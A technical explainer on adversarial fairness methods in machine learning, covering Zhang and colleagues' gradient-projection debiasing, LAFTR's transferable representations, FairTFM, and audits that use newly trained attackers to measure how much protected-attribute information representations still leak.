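Write g_y for the gradient of the classifier's loss and g_s for the gradient of the adversary's loss, both taken with respect to the classifier's weights W. The adversary updates its own weights in the ordinary way. With step size μ, the classifier's update is

W ← W − μ (g_y − proj − α g_s)

where proj = [(g_y · g_s) / (g_s · g_s)] g_s

The first term, g_y, reduces the classifier's loss. The last term increases the adversary's loss, with α as the fairness weight. These two terms alone would be the gradient reversal of the previous section. The middle term is the projection of g_y onto g_s, the part of the classifier's gradient that lies along the adversary's. The projection is zero if g_s is zero.

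For example, a classifier might have two weights, with g_y = (1, 2), g_s = (1, 0), α = 0.5 and μ = 0.1. Without the projection, the bracket is (0.5, 2). The step lowers the classifier's loss by about 0.45, but it lowers the adversary's by about 0.05, so s becomes easier to predict. The projection is (1, 0), and subtracting it changes the bracket to (−0.5, 2). The step then lowers the classifier's loss by about 0.35 and raises the adversary's by about 0.05.

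More generally, a small step raises the adversary's loss by about μα(g_s · g_s), whatever the value of g_y. However, the projection removes the part of g_y along g_s even when that part would lower the classifier's loss and raise the adversary's. Zhang and colleagues trained with Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight separately, so the actual steps could deviate from the projected direction.

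Celis and Keswani (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Learning for Fair Classification*, compared training with and without the projection. They used Adult and artificial versions of it, with income labels changed to raise their correlation with sex from 0.21 to as much as about 0.8. The ratio of the two groups' positive prediction rates was always closer to 1 with the projection. Their adversary included an extra penalty on the difference in average scores, so this is good evidence for the projection but not for the 2018 method as a whole.

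### A model that learns a negative weight

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the method on artificial data. The protected attribute s is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A hidden quantity averages 0 in the first group and 1 in the second, and u and w are two noisy measurements of it. The classifier receives s and u and has to predict whether w is positive. Ordinary logistic regression learns roughly

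ŷ = σ(0.7u + 0.7s)

where σ is the function that turns any number into a probability. Deleting s would not help, because u is a proxy for it. With an adversary for demographic parity, the model becomes roughly

ŷ = σ(0.6u − 0.6s + 0.6)

The weight on s is now negative, which cancels the difference in u between the groups, since u − s has the same distribution in both. With a cut-off of 0.5, the ordinary model gives a positive prediction to 50% of the first group and 92% of the second, although the base rates are 50% and 76%. The adversarial model gives a positive prediction to 76% of each group.

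Equalizing the groups in this way requires treating individuals unequally. For two people with u = 1, one from each group, the ordinary model gives a score of 0.67 to the person in the first group and 0.80 to the person in the second. The adversarial model gives them 0.77 and 0.65.

### What the guarantees assume

The first of the paper's three propositions is that, under certain assumptions, the adversary ends training with no advantage from seeing ŷ. The adversary's loss must be convex in the adversary's weights (bowl-shaped, with no false minima) and concave in the classifier's. The classifier must also be able to ignore its input, the adversary must have a best setting for when the classifier does so, and both networks must converge.

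The other two propositions connect this to fairness. Suppose the best possible adversary still has a loss as high as H(s), the entropy of s. If ŷ depended on s, then H(s | ŷ) would be lower than H(s), and the best adversary would have a lower loss. So ŷ must be independent of s, which is demographic parity. The same argument, conditioned on y throughout, gives equalized odds. A weaker adversary gives a weaker guarantee. For example, if it can only fit straight lines, the result rules out only linear relationships between ŷ and s.

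Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that most uses of neural networks don't meet the convexity assumptions and that convergence is hard to guarantee. The update rule itself makes convergence a strong assumption. After the projection, the remainder of g_y is perpendicular to g_s, so the two can never cancel, and the classifier's weights stop changing only where both gradients are zero. For a logistic regression, g_y is zero only at the ordinary, most accurate model, which is usually not the fair one when base rates differ. In practice, the weights settle because the developer reduces the step size.

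Celis and Keswani prove a bound on the number of steps needed, but they assume that the sizes of the two gradients stay within a fixed factor of each other. One gradient can then reach zero only if the other does, which excludes cases where fairness and accuracy conflict.

### The Adult counts

For the income test, Zhang and colleagues used logistic regression as the classifier and aimed for equalized odds between women and men. The inputs included sex itself and a relationship column with values such as "husband" and "wife". They trained one model with the adversary and one without, and published the counts for 16,281 people in the test set. The first four rows below are those counts, and the rest are calculated from them.

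| | Women, without | Women, with | Men, without | Men, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High earners predicted high | 325 | 327 | 2,062 | 1,840 |
| High earners predicted low | 265 | 263 | 1,194 | 1,416 |
| Low earners predicted high | 120 | 313 | 697 | 533 |
| Low earners predicted low | 4,711 | 4,518 | 6,907 | 7,071 |
| False positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| False negative rate | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |
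| Predicted high in all | 8.2% | 11.8% | 25.4% | 21.9% |
| Share of those predicted high who are | 73.0% | 51.1% | 74.7% | 77.5% |

Without the adversary, 14,005 predictions are correct (86.0%), and with it, 13,756 are (84.5%). With the adversary, the false positive rate is 6.5% among women (313 of 4,831 low earners) and 7.0% among men (533 of 7,604). The false negative rate is 44.6% among women (263 of 590 high earners) and 43.5% among men (1,416 of 3,256). The equalized odds gap is the sum of the differences between the sexes in these two rates. The adversary reduces it from 0.149 to 0.016, a large improvement, while accuracy drops by 1.5 points.

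Neither remaining difference is statistically significant, but that doesn't show the rates are equal. The test set has only 590 high-earning women, and a 95% interval for the difference in false negative rates runs from about −3 to +5 points. The paper also reports only one run per model, so the counts don't show how much the result varies between training runs.

The demographic parity gap falls only from 17.2 to 10.0 points (calculated before rounding). This is not a failure of the method, because 10.9% of women and 30.0% of men in this test set are high earners. A model with equal error rates for women and men at about this level must therefore have a parity gap of about 9.5 points.

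The other changes are harder to defend. The model predicts a high income for 195 more women than before, a net increase of 2 high earners and 193 low earners. Among women predicted to earn more than $50,000, the share who actually earn that much falls from 73% to 51%, while the figure for men rises slightly. The predictive parity gap grows from less than 2 points to 26. The impossibility results imply that some gap of this kind is unavoidable here.

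Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, found the same pattern on Adult without an adversary. When they matched the representations of women and men with the same true outcome, the equalized odds gap fell from 0.28 to 0.08, but the predictive parity gap rose from 0.18 to 0.40.

The false negative rates became equal almost entirely because the model got worse at recognising high-earning men. It missed 222 more of them and found two more high-earning women. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls this "levelling down", which means achieving equality partly by reducing performance for the better-off group, without directly benefiting the other. If a bank used these predictions to offer credit cards, high-earning women would be almost exactly as likely to miss out as before. Women as a group would receive more cards, but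 nearly all the extra cards would go to women with low incomes. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the cards would help those women or leave them with debt they can't afford.

### Training difficulties

At first, training got stuck in local minima, where no small change to the weights helps, and the models often ended up closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds. Zhang and colleagues dealt with this by increasing the fairness weight α over time, setting it to √t at step t, and shrinking the classifier's step size in proportion to 1/t. They still describe the training as "hard to get right and often touchy", and poor settings made it diverge quickly. Celis and Keswani instead reduced α over time and found that the rate of reduction made little difference, so the growing weight may not be essential.

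The adversary's form may be part of the problem. It first sharpens the classifier's score towards 0 or 1, giving v, so that it can respond to the final decision. It then predicts s from a weighted sum of v, v·y and v·(1 − y), plus a constant, with no term for y alone. When v is close to 0 for everyone, all three terms nearly vanish, and the adversary gets almost no information from either the prediction or the true outcome. High earners are mostly men, so y helps predict sex. The classifier can therefore make this adversary's task harder by lowering everyone's score, even after equalized odds holds.

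This would fit a result from Celis and Keswani, who ran the version of the method in AIF360, IBM's open-source fairness toolkit, on their artificial tables. On the three tables with the strongest correlation between sex and income, this version predicted a low income for everyone.

Later users have also had unstable results. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) reports a parity gap of 16.3 ± 7.5 points for adversarial debiasing on Adult, with 81.6% accuracy. AllenNLP's *adversarial_bias_mitigator*, a version for language models, comes with advice to train both networks slowly, start the adversary with small weights, and raise its learning rate if the classifier hides s too well.

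### How much data the adversary needs

The values of s that the adversary trains on may be private or expensive to collect. In *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations*, Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2017) tested how few the adversary needs. Their adversary takes the hidden layer as input through a gradient reversal layer, as in Xie and colleagues' method. The classifier trains on all of the Adult training data, but the adversary trains on a separate sample of 500 to 4,000 people. Without an adversary, accuracy was 82.3% and the parity gap was 19.1 points.

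Even a sample of 500 people, about 1.5% of the training data, clearly affected the fairness measures in most cases. With equal numbers of women and men in the sample, the fairness gaps shrank much more than with a sample that matched the table's proportions, and results varied less over ten runs, but accuracy also fell further. A likely reason is that high-earning women are rare. They make up 3.6% of Zhang and colleagues' test set, so a random sample of 500 would include about 18.

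Beutel and colleagues also varied which true outcomes the adversary's training sample included. Training the adversary only on high earners reduced the gap in error rates among high earners the most, and training it only on low earners did the same for low earners. Zhang and colleagues recommend restricting the sample in this way for equal opportunity.

Beutel and colleagues associate training the adversary on a sample containing both outcomes with demographic parity, but that holds only if the sample has the same base rates as the population. Suppose half the women and half the men in the sample are high earners. This adversary could then learn nothing about sex from a perfect classifier's predictions, but those predictions would still have a parity gap of 19 points in the full table. Parikh and colleagues prove more generally that a representation with the same distribution in both groups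 can lose this property when a group's base rate changes.

Zhang and colleagues compare their error rates with those they attribute to Beutel and colleagues, and conclude that their own method equalises the groups better. The comparison is weak evidence for either design, because Beutel and colleagues' 2017 paper reports gaps between the groups rather than these rates, and they used a different classifier and cut-off.

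### How the toolkits implement it

Developers are more likely to use the method through a software package than to program it from the paper, and the packages differ from the paper in ways that affect the result. In an early version of AIF360, the adversary always receives y, so the target is always equalized odds. The fairness weight is fixed at 0.1, whereas the paper's √t reaches 100 after 10,000 steps. The classifier has a hidden layer of 200 units instead of the paper's logistic regression. The code also applies the projection to each weight matrix separately, which removes at least as much of the classifier's gradient as a single projection would. The current AIF360 documentation lists the same default weight and has no setting for the fairness measure.

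AIF360's documentation describes the predictions as unable to carry any group information that the adversary could exploit. That sounds like demographic parity, and the developers of Orange Data Mining, a visual analysis program that uses the AIF360 code, seem to have read it that way. They tell users that the algorithm focuses on statistical parity and the ratio of positive prediction rates. In *BiMi Sheets*, Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025) reviewed the documentation of 20 such methods across five toolkits. They found that a reader needs advanced knowledge of AI fairness to work out which models AIF360's adversarial method suits or whether it guarantees fairness.

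Fairlearn, another open-source toolkit, lets the user choose between demographic parity (the default) and equalized odds. It has no option for equal opportunity. Its fairness weight stays at 1 unless the user supplies code to change it, and training makes only one pass through the data by default.

Fairlearn's examples on Adult show how much the settings matter. A low income is the positive prediction in these examples, so the rates here are reversed to match the rest of this section. In Fairlearn's *Basics & Model Specification of AdversarialFairness*, a model trained for demographic parity with nearly default settings predicts a high income for 2% of women and 52% of men. The 49-point gap is more than twice the difference in base rates.

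A second example increases the weight as 0.3√t. In the run printed in Fairlearn's *Adversarial Mitigation*, the model predicts a high income for 26% of women and 13% of men, reversing the gap. Fairlearn's *AdversarialFairness Fine Tuning* shows a newer run with the same weight schedule, where the model predicts a high income for 7% of women and 10% of men, with 80.6% accuracy. The parity gap is only 3.3 points, but the model predicts a high income for 9% of people when about 24% have one. These figures imply that it correctly identifies fewer than three in ten high earners.

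## Fair representations for unknown later users: the health-claims test

Zhang and colleagues' adversary makes the predictions of one classifier fairer. That is enough if the organisation that trains the classifier also uses it, but often one organisation holds the data and others make the predictions. Madras and colleagues designed Learned Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations (LAFTR) for this second situation. It trains an encoder whose output should lead to reasonably fair predictions even if later users do nothing about fairness.

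### The data owner and the two buyers

In this scenario, a data owner turns people's records into representations and sells these without knowing what the buyers want to predict. An indifferent buyer wants accurate predictions and doesn't care whether they are fair. A hostile buyer wants to discriminate by the protected attribute s. During training, the classifier stands in for the indifferent buyer and the adversary for the hostile one.

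A representation that protects against the hostile buyer also protects against the indifferent one, because a buyer who isn't trying to discriminate can't produce a larger gap than the largest one the representation allows. Creager (2023), in *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data*, calls such a representation a "fairness bottleneck" because every later prediction has to pass through it.

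The encoder needs s as an input, as in Xie and colleagues' method, but here only the owner has to supply it, and the buyers receive only h.

### Three weights and a score for the adversary

LAFTR has four networks. The encoder, classifier and adversary are the same as before, and a decoder tries to reconstruct the record x from h and s. The first three of these networks to be updated together are the encoder, classifier and decoder, which take a step to reduce

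α L_y + β L_x + γ V

and then the adversary takes a step to increase V. Here L_y is the classifier's loss, L_x is the reconstruction error and V is the adversary's score. The weight α sets how much the known outcome matters, β how much of the rest of the record h should keep, and γ is the fairness weight. Edwards and Storkey had already used this general form. Madras and colleagues changed V.

For demographic parity, their score is

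V = r_A + r_B − 1

where r_A is the average probability that the adversary gives to "A" for people who are in group A, and r_B is the same for group B. If the adversary makes definite guesses, these are the shares of each group that it recognises. Always guessing "A" gives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and perfect guessing gives 1. Each group has the same influence on V however few people it contains, which is why Madras and colleagues call the loss group-normalised.

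Earlier adversaries used cross-entropy, the logarithmic loss in Xie and colleagues' objective, in which every person counts equally. Madras and colleagues use a small example to show how this can mislead when one group is much larger. Scaled up to 1,000 people, with a representation that is a single 0 or 1, it looks like this:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| h = 0 | 920 | 30 |
| h = 1 | 30 | 20 |

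The best adversary trained on cross-entropy estimates a 3% chance of group B at h = 0 and a 40% chance at h = 1. Both are below 50%, so it always predicts group A and its V is 0. But a buyer who approves only people with h = 0 approves 97% of group A and 60% of group B, a parity gap of 0.37. An adversary trained on V predicts group B only at h = 1. It correctly classifies 97% of group A and 40% of group B, so its V is also 0.37.

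The cross-entropy adversary detects the difference, since its two estimates are far apart, but removing the difference improves the encoder's objective only slightly. Knowing h reduces the uncertainty about the group by only about 0.05 bits, because group B is 5% of the table. Weighting the two groups equally would fix the example even with cross-entropy, so the example supports the group normalisation more than the rest of the new loss. Madras and colleagues concede that their loss can be hard to optimise and that other losses may suit the purpose.

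There is also some evidence that cross-entropy can work. *Deep Fair Learning* (2025) tested a cross-entropy version of LAFTR on predicting whether people in celebrity photographs are young. The gap in true positive rates between women and men was 2.2 points, compared with 26.7 for an ordinary model, and accuracy was 82.1%, compared with 85.0%.

### Why the best adversary's score limits every classifier

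Take any yes-or-no classifier that uses only h. Suppose it approves a share p_A of group A and a smaller share p_B of group B. Now turn it into an adversary, as with the invented lender's decisions, by guessing "A" for everyone approved and "B" for everyone refused. This adversary recognises p_A of group A and 1 − p_B of group B, so its score is

V = p_A + (1 − p_B) − 1 = p_A − p_B

which is the classifier's demographic parity gap. The best possible adversary scores at least as high as this one. No classifier built on h can therefore have a parity gap above the best adversary's score.

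For example, if the best adversary correctly identifies 60% of one group and 55% of the other, the limit on the gap is 0.60 + 0.55 − 1 = 0.15. No classifier could approve 50% of group A and 30% of group B, because an adversary that guessed "A" for everyone approved and "B" for everyone else would correctly identify 50% of A and 70% of B, and its score of 0.20 would beat the best adversary's. The proof doesn't depend on what the buyer is predicting or why. The limit can't be any lower, because a hostile buyer can use the best adversary's guesses as decisions and get a gap of exactly 0.15.

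In *FARE*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2022) write the same limit as 2 × balanced accuracy − 1, where balanced accuracy is the average of the two recognition rates, here 57.5%. They credit the result to two earlier papers, from 2015 and 2017, and to Madras and colleagues.

For equalized odds, the adversary also receives y, so it can use a different guessing rule for each outcome. Its score is the sum of V among people with y = 0 and V among people with y = 1. For example, one rule guesses "man" for everyone whom Zhang and colleagues' income model without an adversary predicts to be a high earner, and "woman" for everyone else. Among low earners, this rule is right for 9.2% of men and 97.5% of women, a score of 0.067. Among high earners, it is right for 63.3% of men and 44.9% of women, a score of 0.082. The total, 0.149, is that model's equalized odds gap. The best adversary scores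 at least as high as any such rule, so its score is an upper limit on the equalized odds gap of every classifier built on h. This limit holds only for the outcome y that the adversary received.

The adversaries in these proofs use only the classifier's decisions and, for equalized odds, the true outcomes. Madras and colleagues conclude that the best adversary restricted to this information achieves a score equal to the classifier's gap. Training against it amounts to adding that gap to the loss as a penalty, which does not constrain later classifiers built from h. An adversary given h can find differences between the groups that the current classifier does not use.

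### A weak adversary gives no limit

The proof applies to the best possible adversary, but the developer has only the adversary they managed to train. Suppose that adversary recognises 60% and 55%, but a larger network could recognise 85% of each group. The real limit is then 0.70, and the figure of 0.15 does not limit what a buyer can do. Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2021) point out in *Fair Normalizing Flows* that adversarial training minimises a lower bound on the quantity that matters, whereas a guarantee needs an upper bound.

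In principle, the best adversary guesses, for each h, the group in which that h is relatively more common. But an ordinary neural encoder can send many different records to the same h, and nobody has a practical way to calculate how common each h is in each group. So the developer has to train an adversary and hope that it comes close to the best one.

On the Adult dataset, LAFTR's adversary had one hidden layer of eight units. Balunović and colleagues trained a LAFTR encoder on Adult and found that a network of that size predicted sex from the encoder's representation with 72.1% accuracy. A network with three layers of 200 units reached 84.6% on the same representation.

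Even a true limit applies only to buyers who have no data besides h. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) proves that two sets of columns that are each perfectly safe alone can be completely unsafe together. For example, suppose h contains a random coin toss, and another column contains the same toss for women and the opposite one for men. In each column, heads and tails are equally likely for both sexes, but comparing the columns reveals everyone's sex. A buyer who already has other data about the same people may be able to combine it with h in a similar way.

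### The sweep over the fairness weight on Adult

Madras and colleagues first tested whether each of their three objectives, for demographic parity, equalized odds and equal opportunity, improves the corresponding fairness measure. They used the Adult dataset with sex as the protected attribute, set α to 1 and β to 0, and varied γ from 0.1 to 4. After training, they froze the encoder and threw away the other networks. They then trained a new classifier, with no fairness term, on representations of data that the encoder had not seen.

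At small fairness gaps, each objective tended to give the highest accuracy for its own fairness measure. The parity objective also did better at these gaps than the same set-up with cross-entropy. At larger gaps the ranking was less consistent, which Madras and colleagues attribute to unstable adversarial training.

Each point is the median of seven runs, which according to the paper's appendix are seven classifiers trained from different random starting weights after the encoder was chosen. The median therefore gives little information about how much retraining the encoder would change the result, even though the encoder's training is the unstable part.

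The paper shows these results only as curves. A rival method's comparison gives numbers for the three versions of LAFTR, in *Learning Controllable Fair Representations* (2018):

| LAFTR trained for | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 0.029 | 0.244 | 0.027 |
| Equalized odds | 0.125 | 0.074 | 0.037 |
| Equal opportunity | 0.098 | 0.154 | 0.022 |

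Each version has the smallest gap on its own fairness measure, but the parity version has an equalized odds gap of 0.244. Of this, 0.217 is a difference in false negative rates and 0.027 is a difference in false positive rates, which is the equal opportunity gap here. An owner who doesn't know what buyers will predict still has to decide which kind of fairness those buyers will need.

### Reusing the encoder for ten diagnoses

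The main test of later use is on Heritage Health. The version that Madras and colleagues used has over 60,000 patients, and the protected attribute is whether the patient is over 70. They trained the encoder with the equalized odds adversary and the Charlson index as y, then froze it. For each of the ten most common diagnosis groups, they trained a new classifier to predict whether the patient had made an insurance claim in that group that year, a label the encoder had never seen. Between 9% and 60% of patients had made a claim, depending on the group.

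They set β to 1, because without the decoder the adversary would remove everything unrelated to the Charlson index, including information a later user might need. They set α to 0, which worked better in practice, so the encoder never learned to predict the index. The index affected training only through the adversary, which used it to compare older and younger patients with the same outcome.

The health-claims test compared LAFTR with four alternatives. The first trained a separate classifier for each diagnosis directly on the original columns. The other three reused the inner layer of a network trained to predict the Charlson index: an ordinary network, one with a fairness penalty on its predictions, and one with an adversary like Zhang and colleagues' that received only the prediction and y. The table gives the equalized odds gaps for four of the ten diagnosis groups and the averages across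 all ten.

| Diagnosis group | Original columns | Reused, ordinary | Reused, penalty | Reused, output adversary | LAFTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEUMENT | 0.419 | 0.419 | 0.332 | 0.450 | 0.199 |
| ARTHSPIN | 0.280 | 0.323 | 0.373 | 0.337 | 0.188 |
| METAB3 | 0.510 | 0.579 | 0.436 | 0.478 | 0.439 |
| INFEC4 | 0.106 | 0.042 | 0.026 | 0.012 | 0.044 |
| Average of all ten | 0.261 | 0.244 | 0.232 | 0.249 | 0.158 |

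LAFTR had the smallest gap for seven of the ten groups. Some of these differences are too small to matter, since the paper gives a single value for each model and no measure of spread. LAFTR lost METAB3 by 0.003 and won another group by 0.001. Without those two groups, it still leads six to two. Its accuracy was only slightly lower than that of the other reused representations.

Madras and colleagues report that LAFTR reduces the gap by about 20% on average, relative to the original columns. The values in their table imply about 40%, whether one averages the gaps or the ten percentage changes. The researchers don't explain the difference, but LAFTR's reduction is the largest by either figure.

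The output adversary's results are the best evidence for giving the adversary access to h. On average, its gap was no smaller than the ordinary reused network's. Making the Charlson predictions fair did almost nothing to make the next ten predictions fairer.

LAFTR's clear losses were on INFEC4 and SKNAUT. On SKNAUT the ordinary reused network had the smallest gap, 0.125 against LAFTR's 0.155. Madras and colleagues suspect that some diagnoses are easy to predict without proxies for age, so an accurate model is already reasonably fair. Alternatively, some of these classifiers may predict "no claim" for almost everyone, which also keeps the gap small. Accuracy figures for each diagnosis would help rule this out, but the paper doesn't give them.

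### The age information that remained

Madras and colleagues also trained a new network to guess the age group from each frozen representation. Always guessing the larger group would be right about 74% of the time. The new network reached 78.7% accuracy on the ordinary representation and 76.1% on LAFTR's, so LAFTR removed a bit more than half of its advantage over that baseline.

With the output adversary, the attacker's accuracy stayed at 78.7%, even though adding a decoder to that method had made the two age groups almost identical by maximum mean discrepancy, the distance that Louizos and colleagues used as a penalty. A small distance evidently doesn't mean that an attacker will fail.

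The limit on unfairness depends on the attacker's recognition rate in each group, so an overall accuracy of 76.1% isn't enough to determine it. An attacker that recognises 95% of the larger group and 22% of the smaller one has this accuracy and a score of about 0.17, while one that recognises 85% and 51% has the same accuracy but a score of about 0.36.

The METAB3 result is more worrying because it shows that LAFTR's representation still contained considerable information about age among patients with the same METAB3 outcome. By the theorem above, a classifier with an equalized odds gap of 0.439 can serve as an adversary with a score of 0.439 if it is also given data on which patients made a METAB3 claim.

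### How far fairness can transfer

This is possible because the equalized odds limit applied only to the Charlson index. The theory did not guarantee a small gap for the ten diagnoses. The improvement on those diagnoses is an experimental finding, and it may depend on how closely a diagnosis is related to the index.

Lechner and colleagues prove that no training method can fully provide the missing guarantee. When at least one of two different outcomes in the same population has different base rates in the two groups, no representation can allow perfect prediction of both outcomes and also ensure that every classifier built on it satisfies equalized odds for both.

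The proof splits each group into four kinds of people: those with both outcomes, only the first, only the second, or neither. A perfect predictor of the first outcome is a classifier built on h, so it must satisfy equalized odds with respect to the second outcome. The ratios of "both" to "only the second" and of "only the first" to "neither" must therefore be the same in the two groups. Applying the same argument to a perfect predictor of the second outcome shows that the ratios of "both" to "only the first" and of "only the second" to "neither" must also match. If all these ratios match, the four shares match too, so the base rates must be equal, which contradicts the assumption.

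Demographic parity doesn't involve y, so a limit on the parity gap carries over to any new outcome in the same population. That limit can fail in a different population. Suppose a classifier approves 40% of each group, but one bank branch mostly attracts applicants it would approve from group A and applicants it would refuse from group B. The parity gap at that branch will be large. Lechner and colleagues show that for any classifier that doesn't give everyone the same decision, some population makes the parity gap at least this large. They conclude that seeking a fair representation for all later uses is "basically a futile effort".

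Partial improvements are still possible. The theorem on two outcomes rules out combining perfect accuracy with zero gaps, and LAFTR achieved neither but still reduced most of the gaps. *Fair Representation* (2021) interprets the mathematics more favourably, concluding that a representation can satisfy seven group measures exactly if base rates are equal and approximately if they aren't. An owner can reasonably promise smaller gaps for a population like the one in the training data, but should test that promise again for each new use.

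Later tests on Health support this caution. In 2025, *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* reported that LAFTR met a chosen parity limit on validation data but often exceeded it on new data, and more often still on a new prediction task. Jovanović and colleagues left LAFTR out of their main plots because others had found it unstable, and compared four newer methods on five diagnosis groups. For metabolic conditions, only two of the four reduced the parity gap to 0.05, with accuracies of 66.1% and 65.3%. With a limit of 0.20, the best accuracy was 75.0%.

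### A model for tables it has never seen

LAFTR's encoder works for new outcomes, but only on the table and protected attribute it was trained on. In *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) trained a single model, FairTFM, to handle new tables and new protected attributes as well. A tabular foundation model is first trained on many tables. The user then gives it some rows with known outcomes, and it predicts the outcomes of other rows without further training.

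FairTFM trains on artificial tables. For each table, the training program picks a random column as the protected attribute and removes it from the inputs. If the column contains continuous numbers, the program divides them into groups. The model receives this attribute for the example rows but not for the rows it has to predict, and an adversary behind a gradient reversal layer tries to guess the missing values. Because the protected column changes from table to table, the model has to learn to hide whichever attribute is marked in the examples.

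On 120 prediction tasks from US census surveys, the fairness gaps were 32–75% smaller than those of the strongest ordinary foundation model, and accuracy was 2–11% lower. Kenfack and colleagues also trained new attackers on the representations for an income task in Alabama, with sex, race and age in turn as the protected attribute. They measured success by AUC, the chance that an attacker ranks a random member of a group above a random non-member (0.5 for guessing). AUC fell from 0.746 without the adversary to 0.542 at the highest fairness weight.

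This is a much larger reduction than LAFTR's on Health, although the data and the measure are different. FairTFM also protects against less, because it relies on the user to mark the protected column, whereas in LAFTR's scenario the owner chooses what to hide before the buyer receives anything. FairTFM can help an indifferent user who is willing to mark the column, but a hostile user can leave it unmarked.

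## Testing for hidden information with a newly trained attacker

An adversary's accuracy during training is a poor measure of leakage, because the encoder has had thousands of steps to adapt to that one network. Researchers therefore usually train a new attacker on the finished representation h. If this attacker can predict the protected attribute s on new records, h contains information about s. Failure is inconclusive because another attacker may still succeed.

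Information theory makes this precise. The information about s in h is H(s) − H(s | h), and no attacker's average logarithmic loss can be lower than H(s | h). So

information about s in h ≥ H(s) − attacker's loss

With two groups of equal size, H(s) is 1 bit, so if an attacker's loss is 0.4 bits, h contains at least 0.6 bits about s. A loss of 1 bit gives a lower bound of 0 bits, which holds for any h.

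### Two bits that are harmless separately

Suppose groups 0 and 1 are equally large and h consists of two bits. The first bit, b, is a fair coin toss. The second is b xor s, which equals b in group 0 and the opposite of b in group 1.

| | b = 0 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Group 1 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

Each bit is 1 for half of each group, so neither bit alone predicts s. Together they reveal it exactly, because the bits match in group 0 and differ in group 1. A lender who approves people only if their bits differ has a parity gap of 100 points. The coin-toss example of Lechner and colleagues works the same way, except that one of its two bits was outside h.

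A logistic regression trained on these bits gives each a weight of zero and predicts a 50% chance of group 1 for everyone. Some linear rules do better, such as guessing group 1 whenever at least one bit is 1, which is right three times out of four. Logistic regression doesn't find this rule because it minimises logarithmic loss rather than errors. A network with two hidden units can compute s exactly, as max(0, h₁ − h₂) + max(0, h₂ − h₁).

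Suppose the logistic regression is the adversary during training. The gradient it passes back to h is (q − s)w, where q is its estimate of s and w is its weights. The weights are zero, so the encoder gets no signal from the adversary. The adversary stays at chance even though h reveals s completely. Real encoders are usually deterministic, but any detail unrelated to s, such as whether someone's age is an odd number, could serve as b in place of a coin toss.

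### Other ways for an adversary to fail

A larger adversary would solve the two-bit example, but it would still always be partly out of date because the encoder keeps changing. If the encoder swaps the codes for women and men, the adversary's guesses become wrong, although a new attacker could easily learn the swapped code. Jaiswal and colleagues write that the adversary should ideally train to convergence before each encoder update, but that this is too slow in practice, so they give it five updates for each encoder update.

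*Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations* illustrates the instability with a game in which the encoder, classifier and adversary have one weight each. When the classifier's weight is fixed at zero, the encoder's and adversary's weights circle the equilibrium without reaching it. The input in this game contains no information about s, so the example illustrates only the training dynamics.

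Training can also get stuck even when a perfect solution exists. Balunović and colleagues built an artificial dataset where reversing the sign of both input numbers for one group makes the groups identical and still allows almost perfect prediction of the outcome. They ran adversarial training 100 times from different starting points, and it rarely found a representation that hid the group.

Finally, the encoder may make s hard for one particular network to predict from h. Suppose one number in h is 5.001 for women and 4.999 for men. A network with ordinary starting weights gives almost the same output for both and would need a weight in the thousands to separate them confidently. Standard scaling, a routine step that subtracts a column's average and divides by its standard deviation, turns these values into +1 and −1 if the groups are equally large. This makes the difference easy to learn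 without adding any information.

### The audit of two near-perfect results

Two adversarial methods had reportedly removed almost all information about s from Adult with almost no loss of accuracy. MaxEnt-ARL, the method of *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations*, trains the encoder to make the adversary as uncertain as possible rather than wrong. Its income accuracy was 84.6%, compared with 85% on the original data, and a new attacker guessed sex with 65.5% accuracy. Always guessing "man" would be correct 67% of the time, so the attacker's result reflects its own weakness more than the removal of sex from the representation.

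The other method uses one network to encode everything about a person and another to produce a "mask" of numbers between 0 and 1 that multiplies this encoding. It predicted income with 85% accuracy, while a two-layer attacker identified people's group with 67% accuracy, the same as always guessing the larger group. *Invariant Representations through Adversarial Forgetting*, the source of the method, concluded that it "completely removes" the information.

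Gupta, Ferber and colleagues re-examined MaxEnt-ARL and Adversarial Forgetting on Adult in an appendix to *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*. They used representations of eight numbers and an adversary with one hidden layer of 50 units. They varied the fairness weight from 0.1 to 100 for MaxEnt-ARL and from 0.001 to 50 for Adversarial Forgetting, then trained new attackers with the same design as the adversary. These attackers could not predict sex at all from the raw representation, but could do so easily after standard scaling.

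Gupta and colleagues plot the attackers' accuracy against the fairness weight, with a majority baseline of about 68%, but they don't print the values. Balunović and colleagues essentially reproduced the attack at one setting of each method and give these figures for Adult:

| Method | Income accuracy | Attacker like the training adversary | Attacker after preprocessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxEnt-ARL | 85.9% | 50.0% | 85.2% |
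| Adversarial Forgetting | 86.0% | 66.7% | 74.5% |

The 50.0% suggests that the attack figures are balanced accuracies, since always guessing "man" gives an ordinary accuracy of 67%. If so, the 85.2% means that a classifier built on MaxEnt-ARL's representation could have a parity gap of about 70 points. The 66.7% for Adversarial Forgetting is harder to interpret, because it would mean no detected leakage if it is an ordinary accuracy, but would mean that even the weaker attacker found a lot of leakage if it is a balanced accuracy.

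The success of scaling is a particular problem for the mask. The 2019 paper notes that, with exact arithmetic, only a mask value of exactly zero destroys information, because multiplying by 0.01 can be undone by multiplying by 100. It argues that adding noise is unnecessary because rounding errors in real computers would erase the remaining information, but the audit suggests that rounding did not erase enough.

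Gupta and colleagues let the adversary in MaxEnt-ARL rescale h during training by adding batch normalisation, which standardises values within each small batch. The results hardly changed, so the adversary's insensitivity to small values is not the whole explanation.

### What ordinary classifiers did with the representations

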